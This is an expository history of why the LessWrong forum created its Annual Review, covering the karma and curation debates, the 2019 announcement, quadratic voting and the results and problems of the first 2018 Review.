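# Why LessWrong Created Its Annual Review: Origins and Rationale

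## LessWrong before the Review: karma, curation and the 2018 debate about peer review

The LessWrong Annual Review is a yearly process in which users of LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality and artificial intelligence, nominate, review and vote on old posts. Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that runs the site, announced the first one in November 2019 in *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (posting as Raemon, 2019) and called it an experiment. Each Review is named after the year of the posts it covers and starts after that year has ended. The 2018 Review ran from November 2019 to January 2020, and the 2019 Review began at the end of 2020. LessWrong describes every post in a Review as between one and two years old. The team chose that delay after two years of discussion about what the site's ordinary signals of quality missed.

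### The forum and its relaunch

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in November 2006 and written mainly by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. He arranged them into ordered collections that users still call the Sequences. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, while Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, moved most of his work to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Posts on LessWrong became fewer and weaker. Activity fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, and Bloom (2019), in a short history of the site, recalled that some people declared it dead.

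In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over the site and relaunched it on new code as LessWrong 2.0. The launch statement, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, lists Habryka and Ben Pace as full-time staff and Matthew Graves as a part-time overseer from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI safety. Arnold, a LessWrong organiser since 2011, helped as a part-time web developer, and Ruby Bloom was writing for the team by 2019. Arnold posts as Raemon, Habryka as habryka, Pace as Benito or Ben Pace, and Bloom as Ruby.

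The relaunch was provisional at first. The team planned an open beta, then a vote among established users on whether to move the new site to the old address. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* said the team would probably turn LessWrong into an archive if users voted no. The vote opened on 11 March 2018, a week before Arnold published his essay on peer review.

### Journals, textbooks and a canon that can change

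In *LW 2.0 Strategic Overview*, posted on 15 September 2017, habryka (2017) explained what the new site was for. He blamed LessWrong's decline mainly on a lack of ownership, since nobody had the motivation, mandate and resources to fix problems as they came up. Once the site had clear ownership, he saw three bottlenecks: moderators lacked usable tools, the average reader had to wade through too much weak writing, and, the biggest in his view, users could not build on one another's work. To do so, they needed to archive what was important and stop the site from being mainly a stream of news.

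His example was Facebook, where much of the community's discussion had gone. He could read an excellent exchange there and forget it a week later. Even if he remembered it, the exchange had no title to cite and was hard to link to. He wrote that the community could not build on its best ideas of the previous five years because it did not know what they were.

Habryka's model for doing better was physics. Physicists publish new ideas in journals. Ideas that prove new, important and true eventually go into textbooks, and the next generation of students learns from those textbooks before writing papers of its own. Habryka compared the rationality community to a physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and a single textbook about ten years old. He wanted posts to enter the community's canon, the writing that members treat as shared reference points, if they were good enough. He also wanted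 a strong enough argument against a piece of the canon to lead to that piece being changed or replaced.

Some of this already existed when he wrote. The front page had a section for core reading, which held Yudkowsky's essays, a collection of Alexander's best posts and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Any user could assemble a sequence from their own or other people's posts, and the team meant to feature the most upvoted and most important ones. The plan lacked the middle step of the physics pipeline, in which people would go back to a post, test it and decide whether it belonged in the textbook. The site relied on votes and its moderators' taste for that judgement.

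### Karma and curation

Karma is the score that a post, comment or user gets from other users' votes. On the new site those votes were unequal from the start. In Habryka's first version a vote counted for the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's own karma. A user with 25 karma had a vote worth 2 and a user with 3,125 karma a vote worth 5, so each extra point of voting power took five times as much karma as the last. His reasoning was that people who regularly produce insights are better at spotting them. Later rules, which the Alignment Forum's *Vote Strength* page summarises, are simpler for ordinary votes: one click is worth 1 point from a user with no karma and 2 points from a user with 1,000. Users can also click and hold to cast a strong vote, which counts for more. (The Alignment Forum is a forum for AI safety researchers that the LessWrong team launched in 2018.)

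The front page then ranked posts by a combination of karma and age, a system modeled on the technology site Hacker News. Posts needed votes soon after publication to stay visible, and even good posts moved down the page as they aged.

Users questioned what karma measured even before the open beta. In the comments on *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, one user objected that karma rewarded quantity more than quality. Another proposed scoring users by K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R, where U and D are the upvotes and downvotes a user has received, P is the number of posts and comments they have written, and R is how many times people have read those posts and comments. Votes and reads both grow with output, so dividing votes by reads gives roughly the average quality, and the small exponent on P adds modest credit for volume. A user with 1,000 contributions would score about eight times as much as a user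 with one contribution of the same quality, compared with a thousand times as much under a plain total. A third commenter pointed out that readers do not vote independently, because a new reader is less likely to upvote a post that already has a high score, even if they think it is excellent. Habryka agreed that prolific authors had an advantage and suggested several remedies, but all of them still relied on what readers thought at the time of reading.

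LessWrong used curation to address the limits of voting. Moderators chose posts for a separate section that readers could follow by email or RSS. Habryka planned for them to curate an average of three posts a week, based on whether a post seemed important enough to become common knowledge. Technically, common knowledge is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In practice, it meant that a writer could mention an idea without explaining it again.

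### Arnold's essay and the two meanings of canon

By March 2018 the team doubted that curation could do this job. In *Musings on LessWrong Peer Review*, Arnold, writing as Raemon (2018), wrote up recent conversations with Habryka and with Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in the same community. He presented the essay as unpolished thinking and proposed no specific plan.

Moderators were curating about three posts a week, which suited readers who wanted regular good material and gave authors a fair chance of being picked. At that rate, though, being curated did not mean very much, since a post better than 90% of the others on the site might still look unimportant six months later. The team had wanted curation to be a big deal but found this hard to keep up, and it considered raising the bar or adding a category above Curated. An early idea was to rename the Curated section "Common Knowledge" and raise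 its standards slightly, but Arnold did not want to blur a useful technical term. Another candidate was "Canon", which came with the idea of looking back every few months to see which posts were likely to last.

People disagreed about what "canon" meant. For Arnold and Mowshowitz, a canon was mainly historical: famous works that people expect you to have read, whether or not they are the clearest or most rigorous treatment of their subject. Someone may have written a better *Hamlet*, but people who care about that tradition will still want to read the original. Arnold's example from the community was "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander's essay on how competition can trap people in outcomes that none of them want. Arnold called Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* "(sort of) a more formal and rigorous version", but he would keep the essay in the canon for its poetry and emotional force,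 and because longtime readers use pieces of it as shorthand.

Habryka thought that the canonical text for an idea should be whichever one the community wants people to use as the reference, and that the choice might change over time. He pointed out that the people who settled the canon of the Bible had selected stories and revised their order. Pace had recently spent several weeks on a plainer explanation of common knowledge, which he hoped would replace an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the nearest thing he could find to a standard introduction. Aaronson's essay was built around a logic puzzle that Arnold still struggled with after several hours.

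On the historical view, all of the Sequences belong in the canon and nothing ever needs to be removed, so the work consists of recognising what is already famous. On Habryka's view, a post can lose its place. Arnold thought many of the Sequences might do so, because psychology's replication crisis had weakened some of their evidence, some concepts had turned out to matter less than they had seemed, and some of the writing was not very good. Maintaining this kind of canon requires people to keep going back to old posts, which neither karma nor curation gave them a reason to do.

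Science was an imperfect guide. Arnold observed that once a result has passed peer review and reached the textbooks, it can be hard to persuade people that it is wrong. A community could be very careful about what it admits or, more ambitiously, reward people who get things removed. He also listed familiar complaints about academic reviewing: reviewers get little thanks, the quality of reviews varies widely, and journals and conferences involve gatekeeping and odd social games. He linked academics' hard-to-follow writing to Chris Olah's idea of research debt, the backlog that accumulates when people publish ideas without explaining them clearly enough for others to build on.

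He wanted something like Distill, an online journal known for clear explanations of machine learning, but for rationality and the forum's other subjects. He was not interested in academic prestige. He also wanted to protect early-stage thinking, since many of the best contributors had told him they felt intense pressure to perfect their ideas before publishing and so kept them private.

### Objections in the comments

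One commenter thought the comparison with peer review was a mistake, because in science the process seemed either very time-consuming or, for papers that were neither brilliant nor terrible, close to random. Arnold replied that he had chosen the title to signal an ambition to be "legibly good" in the way that science tries to be. He said the aim was to do better than science, so the site might end up with quite different procedures, and he was not sure it should have anything formally called peer review. His reply did not explain who would do the reviewing or why their verdicts would be less arbitrary than a journal's.

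Another comment in the thread suggests that reviewers might be hard to find. Before entering an AI alignment essay contest, a user emailed friends for feedback, and more than 70% replied. After the essay won $2,000, the user asked publicly for feedback in the top comment on the prize announcement and got three short comments. This is a single case, but it fits the complaint that reviewing is thankless and suggests that an open invitation to criticise will not be enough.

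A longer comment warned that when a lively forum produces good work, expectations rise and people stop posting. This had happened on the old LessWrong, which had a section called Main for serious posts and one called Discussion for lighter ones. Users later started separate threads inside Discussion to lower the bar again. Alexander had described the same failure in a passage that Habryka quoted in 2017, saying that hardly anyone felt confident enough to post in Main, so nearly everything ended up in the low-effort section. The commenter suggested judging qualities that readers can assess from the text itself, such as rigour, separately from those they can assess only later, such as importance. A relaxed and somewhat noisy forum could then exist beside a carefully chosen canon.

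Arnold replied similarly to another commenter, who had argued that extra quality thresholds do not turn a first draft into a finished explanation, because the two serve different purposes. Arnold agreed and said that the site should make early ideas, drafts and finished work all more visible, without expecting one person to do every stage. He thought that if posts felt more like drafts, and only thoroughly tested ideas entered the canon, authors would have less reason to fear looking foolish or spreading a bad idea. His model was a post by the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant on how a measure fails once people optimise for it. Readers supplied examples that made the post clearer, and someone later reworked it into a formal paper.

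Another proposal was to drop the idea of a list and rely on links. Its author argued that scientists don't read every paper in their field but follow references when they need to. Arnold liked links as a rough equivalent of citations, though he noted that authors could game them. He suggested charting which posts other posts depended on most, partly to show which claims most needed checking. But readers who only follow links never know how much of the core material they have covered, so they cannot tell what others have read.

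Several commenters agreed that posts should be judged some time after publication. One would admit a post to the canon only after it had been public for a while without meeting a convincing counterargument. Another said the decision had to wait because some posts last better than others. Arnold replied that part of the idea had been to ask which posts "after 6 months or so, still seem relevant". Waiting addresses the worry about rising standards, since authors don't have to meet the higher standard when they publish, but it doesn't make reviewing less work.

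### From an open question to a yearly award

Arnold had promised follow-up essays on what peer review is for and what makes criticism useful at different stages of an idea, but he never wrote them. In June 2019, fifteen months after his essay, Bloom, posting as Ruby, described the team's thinking in *LW2.0: Community, Culture, and Intellectual Progress*. Its "ongoing debates" still included whether LessWrong could set up its own peer review process, whether to bring back something like Main and Discussion, and how best to encourage unpolished ideas. Some of the team already feared a drift towards "insight porn", writing that gives readers a pleasant sense of discovery but adds little of substance.

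The team also had another project ahead of peer review. Bloom wrote that a platform for open research questions had taken up much of its recent attention. The archive by then held more than 23,000 posts with non-negative scores, and for readers who wanted the best of them, Bloom listed the ten most upvoted posts of each year from 2010 to 2018. The team could therefore already look back by year, but only by karma. It announced the Review five months later.

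The Review's yearly format came partly from the Oscars. In a comment under the announcement, Arnold said that one of the Review's original inspirations was a blog post he had once read about the awards. Its author wanted them to be given several years after a film's release, preferably about ten, so that voters could judge which films they still liked. The delay would also remove the incentive to release serious films in November and December, just before the voting.

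Arnold shortened the delay because of LessWrong's own history. The golden age of the Sequences was ten years before 2019 and hardly needed rediscovering. What he called the "Dark Times", when little of interest appeared, were five years before. He thought a one-year delay would provide enough of the same benefit. He explained this in a reply to a user who had noticed that posts published before the end of December would be eligible a year sooner and was now looking through old drafts. Arnold was amused that he might have accidentally brought back Oscar season. Graves, who posts as Vaniver, thought an author who only wanted to win should publish in January, because some voters would read the year's posts in order and tire before the end.

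## The November 2019 announcement: its goals, arguments and first critics

Arnold posted the announcement on 21 November 2019 (UTC), after about three weeks of discussion with the team and a couple of people he had asked for feedback. He opened with Habryka's physics pipeline. For the past couple of years, Arnold had worked mostly on its early stages, through features such as shortform, a place for brief, informal posts where people could think aloud. The Review was his attempt to work on the later stages.

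Writing as Raemon, he gave the review three goals. The first was to improve the long-term incentives, feedback and rewards for authors. The second was to produce a "Best of 2018" sequence and a printed book for people who want to find the site's best writing but don't follow it day to day. The third was to create common knowledge of what the community believed about controversial posts.

### What karma and comments miss

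LessWrong authors in 2019 could hope for comments, votes and citations in other people's posts. Arnold thought these rewards were fine but too small for some valuable work. Rigorous posts tend to attract few comments because they contain less to criticise, their faults take more effort to find, and building on them may require knowledge that few readers have. Comments and votes instead encourage clickbait and controversy. People often forget a post once it leaves the front page, so its author gains little by correcting or updating it.

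Arnold gave no figures for any of this, but one commenter's experience fitted his account. This user mostly wrote comments, and took it as a good sign when one got many upvotes and no replies beyond thanks. The user suggested that, by the same measure, a post with many highly upvoted replies might be less useful or more flawed than it looked, unless it had asked for ideas.

Arnold also had in mind posts that open with a label such as "epistemic status: thinking out loud". He wanted people to keep writing them. But if such a post has become the best reference on its subject two years later, new readers still find a rough draft, and the ordinary karma system doesn't reward the author for cleaning it up.

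Karma also didn't show clearly what the community believed. People upvote some posts because everyone agrees that they are true and important, and others because they contain an exciting hypothesis, but the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Disagreement appears only in the comments, most of which come from a vocal minority. Arnold therefore wanted the Review to end in a vote on which posts seemed useful in retrospect and which seemed "epistemically sound", meaning roughly that their claims and reasoning held up.

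### Rewards instead of filters

Arnold preferred to encourage better posts through what he called "escalating positive rewards" than to demand more of posts before giving them any recognition. He argued that if moderators curated only posts that were extremely well written, rigorous and useful, they would curate basically nothing. He proposed to leave Curated as it was and add a level above it, for posts that other people had scrutinised and that the author had most likely rewritten at least once.

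This left room for unfinished work. In a later appeal for reviewers, *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, Arnold recalled spending a lot of time defending authors' right to brainstorm or pursue an odd idea in their own way. He wrote that good thinking needs a stage of generating ideas freely and a stage of pruning them. The Review belonged to the pruning stage, so critics were welcome. This was, in effect, a reply to the commenter who had warned in 2018 that rising expectations make people stop posting.

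Arnold said he was unsure about much of the rest. LessWrong posts range from empirical claims to philosophy, and it is often hard to judge directly whether a post is true or useful. Team members disagreed about what sort of evaluation would be most useful or practical. Arnold did not know whether to trust an open process, which draws on the wisdom of crowds, or the private judgement of a few thinkers. The plan combined the two. Users would nominate, review and vote in public, and the moderators would then use the results as input for a book they edited at their own discretion.

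Arnold was most confident that the Review should look only at older posts. A new post often feels exciting, but after a year readers can ask whether it has become a tool they think with. He had considered delays of five and ten years, but rejected them because of the site's uneven history. The team had originally planned to cover 2017 and earlier years as well. Arnold told a commenter that they had narrowed the Review to 2018 because the process was complicated enough for a first attempt, and that later Reviews would probably include some way to bring in older works. He also hoped that future Reviews could reconsider posts that had already passed, if something like a replication crisis had since damaged them.

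A year is a short wait for this purpose, and the wait was even shorter for some posts. A post from the last week of December 2018 was less than eleven months old when nominations opened.

### The planned process

From 20 November to 1 December, users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate posts from 2018, with a note on how each had been useful to them over the long term. Arnold did not explain the karma threshold in the announcement, but he came closest in the comments, where he said he wanted debate to focus on concepts that several long-term members thought worth the community's attention. The threshold also fits Habryka's reason for giving high-karma users stronger votes. Pace later wrote in *2018 Review* that 430 users were eligible to vote.

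Nominations had to narrow more than 2,000 posts from 2018, by Pace's count in *The Review Phase*, to the 50 to 100 contenders Arnold was aiming for. Arnold waited to see how many people took part before deciding how many nominations a post would need, then set the number at two. One nomination meant that somebody had liked a post and taken the time to say so, and a second seemed to him a fairly substantial step up. In the end, 75 posts qualified.

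To help people find posts, Arnold linked to a list of all 2018 posts sorted by karma and another that grouped them by month. These tools fit poorly with the case against karma, because anyone who started at the top of the karma list and stopped early would mostly see posts that the old system had already rewarded.

Reviews would run through December. Arnold asked reviewers to say how a post had been useful, how it connected to other ideas, whether it was sound, how the author could improve it and what further work they would like to see. Only posts with at least one review would go to the vote. Authors could withdraw their posts. They could also leave them in and warn that they had no time to revise, but those posts might not get a prominent place in the book.

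Arnold wanted the discussion to continue after a review was posted. He linked this to "Four Layers of Intellectual Conversation", a 2016 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that serious debate needs a thesis, a critique, a response to the critique and a further reply from the critic. Without the later steps, a critic can be careless because no answer is expected, and an author can give a weak answer because nobody will check it. In the Review, the old post was the thesis and the review was the critique. Arnold encouraged authors to say where they disagreed with their reviewers and to update their posts where they agreed. He made no special arrangement for critics to reply again, although they could do so in the comment threads.

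The team offered prize money in response to the old complaint that reviewing is thankless. It offered $2,000 for the top three to five posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews, and Arnold later said that it had matched the two sums deliberately. The moderators would choose the winning posts themselves and could reward zero to ten reviews, depending on what came in. Members of the LessWrong team could take part but not win.

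Arnold also thought there was something "literally weighty" about seeing one's work in a book. Because a book is much harder to edit than a blog post, authors have more reason to fix mistakes and unclear explanations before it is printed. Authors who preferred to keep an old post as a record of what they once believed could add a link to a newer one. Arnold guessed that the book would contain between 10 and 50 posts, along with the best reviews.

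The voting system was the least settled part of the plan. In the first week of January, users with 1,000 karma would rate each post from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that they would be happy to see it in the "Best of 2018" and 10 meant that it was the best they could imagine. The team would publish the votes with a plain average and perhaps an average weighted by karma. This scale could help editors choose posts for a book, but it could not do what Arnold had promised for controversial posts, because a 4 might come from a voter who found the post sound but dull or from one who found it fascinating but wrong. The scale was replaced before this became a problem. On 20 December, *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (Pace, 2019) proposed a system in which voters have a fixed budget of points and each further vote for the same post uses more points than the last.

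The December issue of *LW Team Updates* (2019) called this the "inaugural" Review, which implied that more would follow. Arnold also expected to repeat it, but he saw a sizable chance that the next one would work differently, so he declined to spend much time on better nomination buttons that people would use for only a week.

### Tenoke and the word "Sequence"

The announcement drew 91 comments. Many dealt with broken links and missing buttons, but a user called Tenoke objected to the project itself. Tenoke had stopped visiting the site after a relaunch he considered botched, and came back because of an email about the Review. He thought there was far too little good material to publish something called a Sequence, and that doing so would cheapen Yudkowsky's originals. Graves pointed him to a post that Graves thought was good enough. Tenoke granted that some posts were decent but still objected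 to the name.

Habryka thought there had been a misunderstanding, since LessWrong already had many collections called sequences, on subjects such as game theory and the neuroscience of happiness, and this would be one more. Arnold described a two-step plan in his reply. The first Review would produce a fairly simple collection, with related posts grouped so that readers could follow the main conversations of 2018. In later years, a few older posts might go through an extra stage and enter a "Major Updates" sequence, which everyone taking part in the site should have read. He expected about one to five posts from each year to get that far, and wanted several years to reflect on them first.

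In another comment he returned to the comparison with physics, likening the Review to an academic journal, which publishes ideas that seem valuable but which nobody has to read in full. *Rationality: A–Z*, the edited version of the Sequences, was more like a textbook. He did not want to add to the textbook in 2019 because the process was new and would have faults, and because one year was too short to decide that something should be required reading.

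Arnold said the delay he was surest about was long enough for an annual collection but not for a canon. His answer dealt with most of what worried Tenoke, since nobody would have to treat the 2018 posts as equal to the originals, but both would still go by the same name. Graves distinguished the Sequences from the abridged and reordered book, and Habryka replied that the name "the Sequences" already covered at least three different orders and collections, because people had kept editing them on the site's wiki.

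### Higher stakes and the "Overton window"

Zack Davis, another longtime user, was critical of the community but welcomed the Review. Arnold had presented the book mainly as an incentive for authors, but Davis thought it could also motivate critics. He normally downvoted or ignored bad posts, but if several people nominated one for a book that claimed to represent the community's best work, he would feel forced to write a rebuttal, even though he had other plans for his energy that month. If others felt the same way, he thought, the higher stakes could produce discussions that would not otherwise happen.

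Arnold sympathised, replying that arguing on the internet takes a lot of time but that a community has to do something like it if its members are to think well together. He hoped to reduce the time this took by concentrating "overton-window fights" into a single month and limiting them to concepts that multiple long-term members wanted the community to endorse. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a group treats as acceptable to discuss.

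Davis found the phrase ominous, although he admitted he had used it himself in the same context. He argued that an idea falls outside the Overton window because it is unpopular, whether or not it is wrong, and that anyone who heard mathematicians describe a mathematical dispute in those terms would worry about their department. He also objected to using the wishes of long-term members as a proxy for the real aim of improving human reasoning, which he saw as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise for it. A machine that outputs something other than 5 for 2 + 3 should not be called a calculator, he wrote, and he applied the same standard to the name "rationality community".

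Bloom replied that he understood the term more neutrally, as whatever a community considers reasonable to discuss without first demanding extraordinary evidence. He said LessWrong's window included physics and history but not astrology, and he thought the community had set it by a much better process than most of society uses. Arnold said this was roughly what he had meant, but added that the word's history was no coincidence and deserved some thought. Arnold also accepted the point about Goodhart's law, but argued that a faulty calculator is worth keeping if it is the most accurate one available, as long as people keep looking for a better one. He invited Davis to suggest improvements. He also said he worried that their argument was more tempting than the duller work of designing the review and voting phases, and Davis agreed to end the discussion there.

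Bloom's reply addressed the wording better than the substance. The karma threshold did give the final vote to established members, and nobody explained how the process would reveal a mistake those members shared. The plan's best protection against this was the review stage, for which Arnold set no karma requirement.

### Useful posts and underrated ones

Daniel Filan ran into a gap in the nomination rule, which asked how a post had been useful. While looking for posts to nominate, he kept finding ideas that he now thought should inform his thinking but had not at the time. One came from a post on what academia is and isn't good at, which he thought was true and important but had paid little attention to. He could not properly nominate such posts under the rule, and he wished for a separate category for underrated posts.

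Arnold saw particular value in checking which ideas people had used, rather than which seemed good. But he told Filan to nominate the post anyway, as long as Filan said he had not used the idea himself. The nomination might prompt somebody who had used it to come forward, and if it didn't, the post could get another chance in a later year. The emphasis on use matters for the argument against karma, because people can only use a post they have read. A post that drew attention through a passing controversy is less likely to pass a test of long-term use, but the test still favours posts that found readers early.

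Filan also asked how the team would pick the best reviews. He thought karma would reflect both whether voters found a review useful and whether they already agreed with it, and that moderators might know too much to judge what helped an ordinary voter. He suggested letting users vote on which reviews were useful, but Arnold worried that the result would be nearly identical to karma. Filan then proposed two buttons, one for agreement and one for helpfulness, which Arnold called an interesting point. Separate buttons would have split two judgements that karma combines, much as Arnold wanted to do for posts.

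Other readers asked about the book. One would endorse a post on Circling, a group conversation practice, only if the book also included much of its comment thread, which would make the section very long. Arnold suggested that reviewers could condense such threads or point to the comments most worth including. If an important post made doubtful claims that its author had no time to fix, Arnold could imagine printing it unchanged, followed by commentary from a reviewer or moderator.

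### What belongs in a review

The most practical difficulty was that people did not know what to write in a review. One user had thought of reviewing several times but felt too confused to start. Arnold had offered book reviews as a model, but most blog posts are too short to need a summary. The user had already given their opinions in long nomination comments, and reposting those seemed silly. The rule that a post needed one review to reach the vote added to the confusion, because it made a review look like another kind of nomination.

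Arnold also struggled when he sat down to nominate posts. He felt paralysed because he didn't know what standards to apply and doubted that he was the right person to decide. He concluded that the Review would work better as an evolving conversation than as many people thinking alone. He urged others to nominate whatever seemed good, briefly if necessary, and to withdraw the nomination later if they changed their minds. However, people who read one another's views before voting no longer judge independently, a weakness that a user had already pointed out in the karma system.

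Arnold suggested that the confused reviewer list a post's actual claims and think about how one could check them, even without running the experiment. He wanted somebody to "look into the dark" for each post and ask how the community would know if it was less useful than it seemed. In a longer comment, *Some open questions and meandering thoughts*, he suggested different tasks for different kinds of post. Empirical claims need spot checks, for example, while a proposed technique raises the question of how many people have tried it and whether it worked. A reviewer might also be upholding the site's standards, advising the author or explaining how the post fits with other ideas. Arnold expected these roles to get mixed up, and passed on a suggestion that reviewers should get a separate text box for each.

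On 9 December Pace gave fuller guidance, with examples. Reviewers could describe how a post had affected them, set it in a wider debate as a good book review does, or test one narrow claim and report what they found. He especially wanted authors to review their own posts, including those they no longer believed. The reviews were meant to help other users decide what belonged in "our annual journal". One of the organisers added in the comments that the instructions had changed within a week because asking people whether a post should go in the book had produced less useful reviews than asking them for information that would help others judge it.

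## The first Review, 2019–2020, measured against its goals

### Quadratic voting

Pace had thought about quadratic voting for only a few hours when he proposed it in December 2019, and he gave readers a week to find serious faults. He wanted a ballot that made voters compare posts. Pace argued that people keep voting for their favourite if every vote takes the same number of points, but eventually do better to spend points on other posts if each extra vote for the same post takes more. A finished ballot therefore records both the order of someone's preferences and how strong they are.

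Each voter had 500 points. The first vote for a post took 1 point, the second 2 and the nth n, so n votes took n(n + 1)/2 points. Somebody who gave 5 votes to one post, 8 to another and 1 to a third would use 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 points. The 500 points were enough for 31 votes for a single post, or 3 votes for each of the 75 nominees with 50 points left over. Negative votes were meant to take as many points as positive ones.

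Jameson Quinn, whose introduction to voting theory was among the nominees, put the chance that quadratic voting was a bad idea at about 50%. The mathematical case for it assumes that individuals vote strategically, casting the votes that best influence the result rather than ones that reflect their honest ratings. Quinn thought people mostly do this when there are factions, and that quadratic voting resists a coordinated faction no better than other methods. But Quinn found it hard to suggest anything better for LessWrong, whose voters were engaged, "very nerdy" and not deeply divided.

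Another commenter worried that voters might see some posts as certain to get into the book and save their points for others, leaving the most admired work with too few votes. The commenter's example was the Embedded Agency series, but a post from that series came first.

Voting also took some effort. Pace thought he could complete a ballot in about 20 minutes, while Arnold needed about two hours of hard work. The team therefore let people start with simple ratings such as "No", which the site converted into quadratic votes. Quinn had suggested something similar.

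### Turnout and mistakes in the count

Pace published the results on 24 January 2020. Of the 430 eligible users, 59 (about 14%) had voted. But many of the 430 no longer used the site. Bloom had counted about 150 who looked at a post at least once a month, and turnout among them would be closer to 40%. That figure is probably a little high, because the team also emailed inactive users, some of whom may have voted.

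"Embedded Agents", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, won. It concerns agents that are part of the world they have to reason about. Yudkowsky took second place with "The Rocket Alignment Problem" and third with "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", an essay on judging each step of an argument by whether it follows. Only 20 of the 75 posts were about AI, but they took three of the top four places.

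A typical post received votes from 17 people. Pace estimated that two or three people with moderately strong views could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, which could move it about ten places. One voter spent 465 of their 500 points on 30 votes against "Realism about Rationality", a post that questions whether rationality can have a clean mathematical theory. Pace estimated that this ballot alone could have moved the post down twenty places or more. He was confident about the very top of the list but told readers not to agonise over whether a post came 42nd or 43rd.

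The team had also made two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the page listed posts with the fewest nominations first instead of in random order, and those posts attracted 15–30% more voters than the rest. The software also gave people one free negative vote on every post they voted against. (The formula n(n + 1)/2 has this flaw when n is negative. It gives 1 for a single vote in favour and 0 for a single vote against.) The team weakened the negative votes of the 18 users who had overspent as a result, which moved a few posts by one to three places. It also threw out a ballot that used 10,000 points, which someone had been able to submit because the page only displayed overspent totals in red and did not block them.

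Even without the mistakes, voters could get more out of their budget. Suppose someone gives 10 votes to each of five posts and none to 45 others, using 275 points. Giving 9 votes to each of the five and −1 to each of the others keeps the same gaps but uses 270. One nominated author noticed that authors had another reason to vote other posts down, since they couldn't vote for their own. This author had subtracted 2 from every default vote but doubted that anyone else had. About 71% of all votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one, so most people had probably just marked what they liked.

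### Why more people did not write reviews

By the end, 39 users had written 120 reviews. Most posts had at least one, but some had none, so the team evidently dropped its rule that only reviewed posts would go to the vote.

With about a week left, 32 people had written 82 reviews. One commenter on *Please Critique Things for the Review!* called the shortage "both puzzling and concerning", and thought that the prize money was too small to motivate most users and that writing something new earned more prestige for the same effort. The posts were also hard to review. Many stated one or two big ideas and spent the rest of the post explaining them, with little evidence for a critic to examine. The critic could only accept the theory or attack it as a whole.

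Other users had more personal reasons. One had made reviewing a priority but found that each post needed a separate careful reading and that it all felt like work. Another disliked passing judgement, no longer remembered most of the posts and did not want to reread them. This user suggested that the editors give karma at least as much weight as the votes, which would have brought back the measure that the Review was meant to correct. Someone else estimated that an hour of reviewing might earn $40 on average, but thought the most likely payment was nothing. (The team later paid Vanessa Kosoy, one of the most upvoted reviewers, $300.)

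One user objected to the whole project, arguing that rational people should assess ideas for themselves and that useful posts will collect citations without help from curators. A supporter of the Review answered that nobody has time to check every post they cite, so a flawed post can become widely cited because each reader assumes someone else has checked it.

Bloom did not think there was a shortage of reviews. Even the optimists on the team had been prepared to write them all themselves, and he calculated that 20–25% of the eligible users who visited each week had written one. But 24 of the first 82 reviews came from authors discussing their own posts. Such reviews help readers learn how an author's views have changed, but they don't provide outside scrutiny. The final week added 38 reviews but only seven new reviewers. Arnold later observed that a few people had done most of the work.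 He thought forums are good at making intellectual work feel like play, but reviewing had not felt that way to some people.

### The vote compared with karma

On 26 February 2020 Arnold posted his assessment. He thought the Review had been worth doing and that the team should do it again, though he had some concerns. The announcement had listed three goals, but he discussed six: finding the best posts, improving long-term incentives and feedback, learning what the community believed about controversial posts, working out how to evaluate blog posts at all, giving users a sense of ownership over the site's intellectual work, and judging how LessWrong as a whole was doing.

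Arnold thought the Review had done a decent job of finding the best posts. The team could not have got the same results by simply sorting the year's posts by karma, since the post with the most karma, "Arbital Postmortem", was not among those featured in the Review. He thought it had made a big difference to ask whether anyone had used a post and was willing to endorse it.

This example is weaker than it looks, because sorting by karma would also have put the eventual winner, "Embedded Agents", near the top. A later karma ranking of 2018 posts, on the page of the nominated essay *Anti-social Punishment*, lists "Arbital Postmortem" at 228 points and "Embedded Agents" at 222.

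LessWrong had also changed its karma system on 1 June 2018, when it introduced strong votes. Until then, every vote had counted at the voter's full strength. "Arbital Postmortem" came out that January and "Embedded Agents" that October, so their original scores were not comparable. Arnold said the team planned to recalculate the old votes under the new rules.

A commenter on the results compared karma with vote totals for all the nominees and found a correlation of 0.355, which means karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in vote totals. Without one post, "Affordance Widths", the correlation was 0.425 and the share about 18%. The relationship seemed fairly steady up to about 150 karma and then became unclear. One reader took this as weak evidence that popular posts gain karma partly because they already have it, but another thought the June change might be the cause.

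These figures cover only posts that two people had nominated. Across all 2,000 or so posts from 2018, the correlation would probably be higher, because most posts with very little karma would presumably also have done badly in the vote. Both measures also favour posts that many people have read, as another commenter noted. The comparison shows that the Review ranked the nominees differently from karma, but whether it ranked them better depends on what the voters were judging.

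### Prestige and "Affordance Widths"

Arnold's main worry was that voting had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. He believed that prestige on LessWrong mostly follows truth and usefulness, so he thought the results were reasonable, but he wanted a process that did not depend on that connection.

Arnold worried most about the score of −140 for *Affordance Widths*, a post about how much room people have between doing too little of something and doing too much. In a job interview, for example, one candidate can be quite forceful or quite reserved and still make a good impression, while another will seem weak, arrogant or both whatever they do. Arnold thought the post's basic idea was true, though he would not have placed it in the top 35. But LessWrong had banned its author, and Arnold doubted that voters would have scored the post nearly so low if they had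 not known who wrote it.

The moderators had asked reviewers to discuss whether the idea was useful and to leave aside whether printing the post would hurt the site's reputation. They said the post would carry a disclaimer if it got into the book. One reviewer deliberately ignored who had written the post and found the concept valuable but the explanation poor, with no clear definition and no concrete example near the start. Another wanted to do the same but thought that knowing the author's aims helped expose a bad step in the argument.

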